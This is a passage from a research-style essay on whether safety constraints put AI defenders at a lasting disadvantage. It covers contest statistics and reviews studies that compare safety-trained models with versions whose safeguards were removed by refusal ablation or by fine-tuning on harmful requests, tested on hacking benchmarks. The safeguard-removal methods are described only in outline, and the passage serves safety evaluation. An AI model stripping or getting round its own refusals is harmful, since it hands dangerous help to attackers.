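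The formula assumes that matches are independent, but repeated matches on one network aren't. Suppose 780 matches take place on 39 networks, with 20 on each, and results from the same network have a correlation of 0.1. Those matches provide only as much information as about 270 independent ones, and the experimenter would need about 2,260 such matches to equal 780 independent ones. Testing one agent at many budgets has the same problem. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) warns that such results aren't independent when they share a trained agent and overlapping tasks. If 45 percent of matches are draws, the experimenter also needs about 1,420 attempts to get 780 decisive matches.

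A precisely measured win rate can still leave the multiple very uncertain. Suppose the constrained agent wins 45 percent of 780 independent matches with equal budgets. The 95 percent interval for its true win rate is 41.5 to 48.5 percent. Tullock's formula converts both ends of this interval into multiples, which depend on how strongly strength responds to resources (α).

| α | Win rate added by doubling the budget of an evenly matched agent | Estimated multiple | 95% interval |
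|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 points | 1.11 | 1.03 to 1.19 |
| 1 | 17 points | 1.22 | 1.06 to 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 9 points | 1.49 | 1.13 to 1.99 |
| 0.1 | 2 points | 7.4 | 1.8 to 31 |

If a doubling adds 17 points, the agent needs only a fraction of one to make up its 5-point deficit, and an error of a few points in the win rate hardly matters. It needs almost three doublings if each adds less than 2 points, and every point of error then changes that estimate by more than half a doubling.

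The table treats α as known, but the experimenter has to estimate it too, which widens the intervals further. If the data are consistent with an α of zero, the multiple could be infinite. Running most of the matches near the budget ratio where the agents seem evenly matched makes the estimate less dependent on Tullock's formula, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty from weak returns to resources.

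### What paired comparisons have found so far

Researchers have already compared safety-trained models with versions meant only to be helpful. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes software, released by the research organisation FAR.AI, that removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and tests the model before and after. One removal method trains the model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The other, refusal ablation, needs no training and removes an internal pattern the model uses when it refuses.

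Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 percent of dangerous requests, while the versions stripped of their safeguards complied with up to 95 percent. Removing the safeguards barely changed the models' scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate how dangerous a model is by multiplying its compliance rate by its accuracy on the test, and they call the difference in this estimate between the two versions the safety gap. The gap widened with model size, mainly because larger models know more. In biology, accuracy rose from about 55 percent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 percent for the largest.

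The safety gap measures how much dangerous help the safeguards withhold, so its widening doesn't mean that safety puts larger models at a greater disadvantage. The toolkit tests answers to questions and can't show who would win a contest, but it does help in choosing a matched pair. Training a model to comply lowered the quality of its answers to harmless questions, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, whereas refusal ablation had little effect. An opponent made by the training method would be weaker in general, so the experiment would underestimate the disadvantage caused by the safety constraint.

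Two newer studies compared pairs of models on security tasks that require an agent to use tools. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested four pairs on 30 small tasks, such as locating a flaw in a program. *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) tested two newer pairs on CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications, and on CyberGym, where the agent has to trigger a known flaw. In both studies, the less restricted model in each pair came from a third party.

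| Model | Tasks | Success, safety-trained | Success, less restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | David and Gervais's tasks | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | David and Gervais's tasks | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | David and Gervais's tasks | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | David and Gervais's tasks | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | CVE-Bench | 21.8% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | CyberGym | 14.2% | 15.8% |
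| GLM 5.3 Flash | CVE-Bench | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | CyberGym | 18.3% | 30.0% |

The Gemma results make safety constraints look like a large handicap, but David and Gervais had set conditions for drawing that conclusion. The less restricted model had to win more often, and it could not have a similar lead on ordinary coding. Both less restricted Gemma models failed the second condition. On simple coding tasks unrelated to security, the larger one succeeded 40 percent of the time and its safety-trained twin never did. The twin also never refused a security task. The two evidently differed in general competence under that test's software, for reasons that may be unrelated to safety rules. The less restricted Llama had the opposite problem and mostly failed to use the tools correctly.

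The only clear difference among Zabihi and Pelaseyed's four main comparisons is the less restricted GLM model's lead over the standard one on CyberGym. That lead would become statistically unclear if just one of the less restricted model's wins were a tie. When the same 120 tasks were run through commercial services, the standard model did better, with 69 successes to 56, although those services used different software and possibly different versions of the models. Reviews of excerpts from 650 runs by the standard models found no refusals, but the excerpts left out most of what the models wrote.

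Zabihi and Pelaseyed also let DeepSeek reason for longer, a small version of varying the budget. On CVE-Bench, the standard model's successes rose from 17 to 22 of 78, while the less restricted model stayed at 14. But on the 20 CyberGym tasks they repeated, the standard model fell from 6 successes to none. With one run per task, it is hard to say whether either change would happen again.

Both versions should run at the same time, as a test by Kassianik and colleagues shows. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol before and after OpenAI verified their account. Its success on hacking puzzles rose from 9.4 to 87.2 percent, as one would expect if it refused less. But its score on the defensive log questions fell from 91.4 to 78.8 percent, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored lower on both. Verification is unlikely to have caused those declines, so something else had probably changed between the runs.

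Developers could produce much cleaner pairs by training the same model twice, with and without the safety examples. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should publish test results from both before and after they add safeguards. In all of these studies, the agents worked on fixed tasks that no opponent was defending, so even perfect pairs wouldn't yield a resource multiple unless the two models competed against each other.

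### What records of real attacks could add

A laboratory contest can't measure how often real attackers create situations in which a safety rule restricts the defender, but a hospital's incident records could. They might show how many of the defender's actions waited for approval, how long each one waited and what the intruder did in the meantime. If approval delayed the response in only 5 of 200 incidents, a contest in which every match depends on getting approval to act on the pharmacy system would exaggerate the disadvantage.

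Incident counts are a poor guide to whether attackers or defenders are winning, because organisations can report only the attacks they notice. If two hospitals each suffer 100 intrusions, and one detects 80 while the other detects 40, the more watchful hospital appears to be attacked twice as often. Response times are also biased, because they leave out the intrusions a defender missed. A defender that catches only clumsy intruders can therefore look very fast. Published accounts are selective too. Hugging Face described how refusals had hindered its investigators, but a company whose model answered would have had less reason to mention it.

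Researchers could use spending figures to estimate how much more a constrained defender pays for the same protection, but organisations often raise their budgets after a break-in, so high spending can accompany frequent attacks even if it improves protection. Attackers' spending is even harder to observe. Investigators learn most about the attackers they catch, who are probably less skilled or less well funded than the rest, so a spending multiple calculated from those cases would tend to be wrong for the strongest attackers.

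The programmes that give verified defenders access to less restricted models offer a better comparison. Researchers could measure whether approved organisations contain intrusions faster than applicants still waiting for a decision, who resemble them more closely than non-applicants do. Developers may approve well-documented firms sooner, which would bias the result, but approving applicants in random order would remove that bias. Serious intrusions are rare at any one organisation, so the study would need many participants or several years.

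### Results for and against a lasting disadvantage

If the multiple stayed near 2 as budgets grew, for example 2.0 at the starting budget, 2.1 at ten times that budget and 1.9 at a hundred times, that would be evidence of a lasting disadvantage, provided that the intervals were narrow and the pattern held across several model generations. The adversary would have to be adaptive, and the constrained agent would need as much time to find permitted substitutes as the adversary had to adapt. A multiple that rose with budgets or with rounds of adaptation would be stronger evidence.

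A multiple that fell from 2 to 1.4 to 1.1 would be evidence against a lasting disadvantage. The shape of the decline also helps identify the cause. A fixed overhead, like the safety monitor in the earlier example, would make the multiple fall faster, from 2 to 1.1 to 1.01. A slower decline might level off above one, so the experimenter would need to test larger budgets before concluding that the gap closes.

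If the constrained agent's win rate levels off at, say, 36 percent however much it spends, no multiple of its adversary's budget would let it draw even in that contest. This would be strong evidence about the rule as written. It would count for less if the next generation of models, or a small exception to the rule, raised the win rate above that level.

Failing to find a difference is not evidence that the constraint causes no disadvantage. To show that the multiple is below 1.1 when α is 1, an experiment has to show that the constrained agent's true win rate with equal budgets is above 47.6 percent. If the agents are equal, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level needs about 2,700 independent matches to have an 80 percent chance of showing this.

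The experimenter should set the margin, the range of budgets and the main comparison before the first match, as the preregistered study of robustness and scale did for its decision rule. With twenty independent comparisons across rules, roles, budgets and opponents, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one shows a difference by luck alone.
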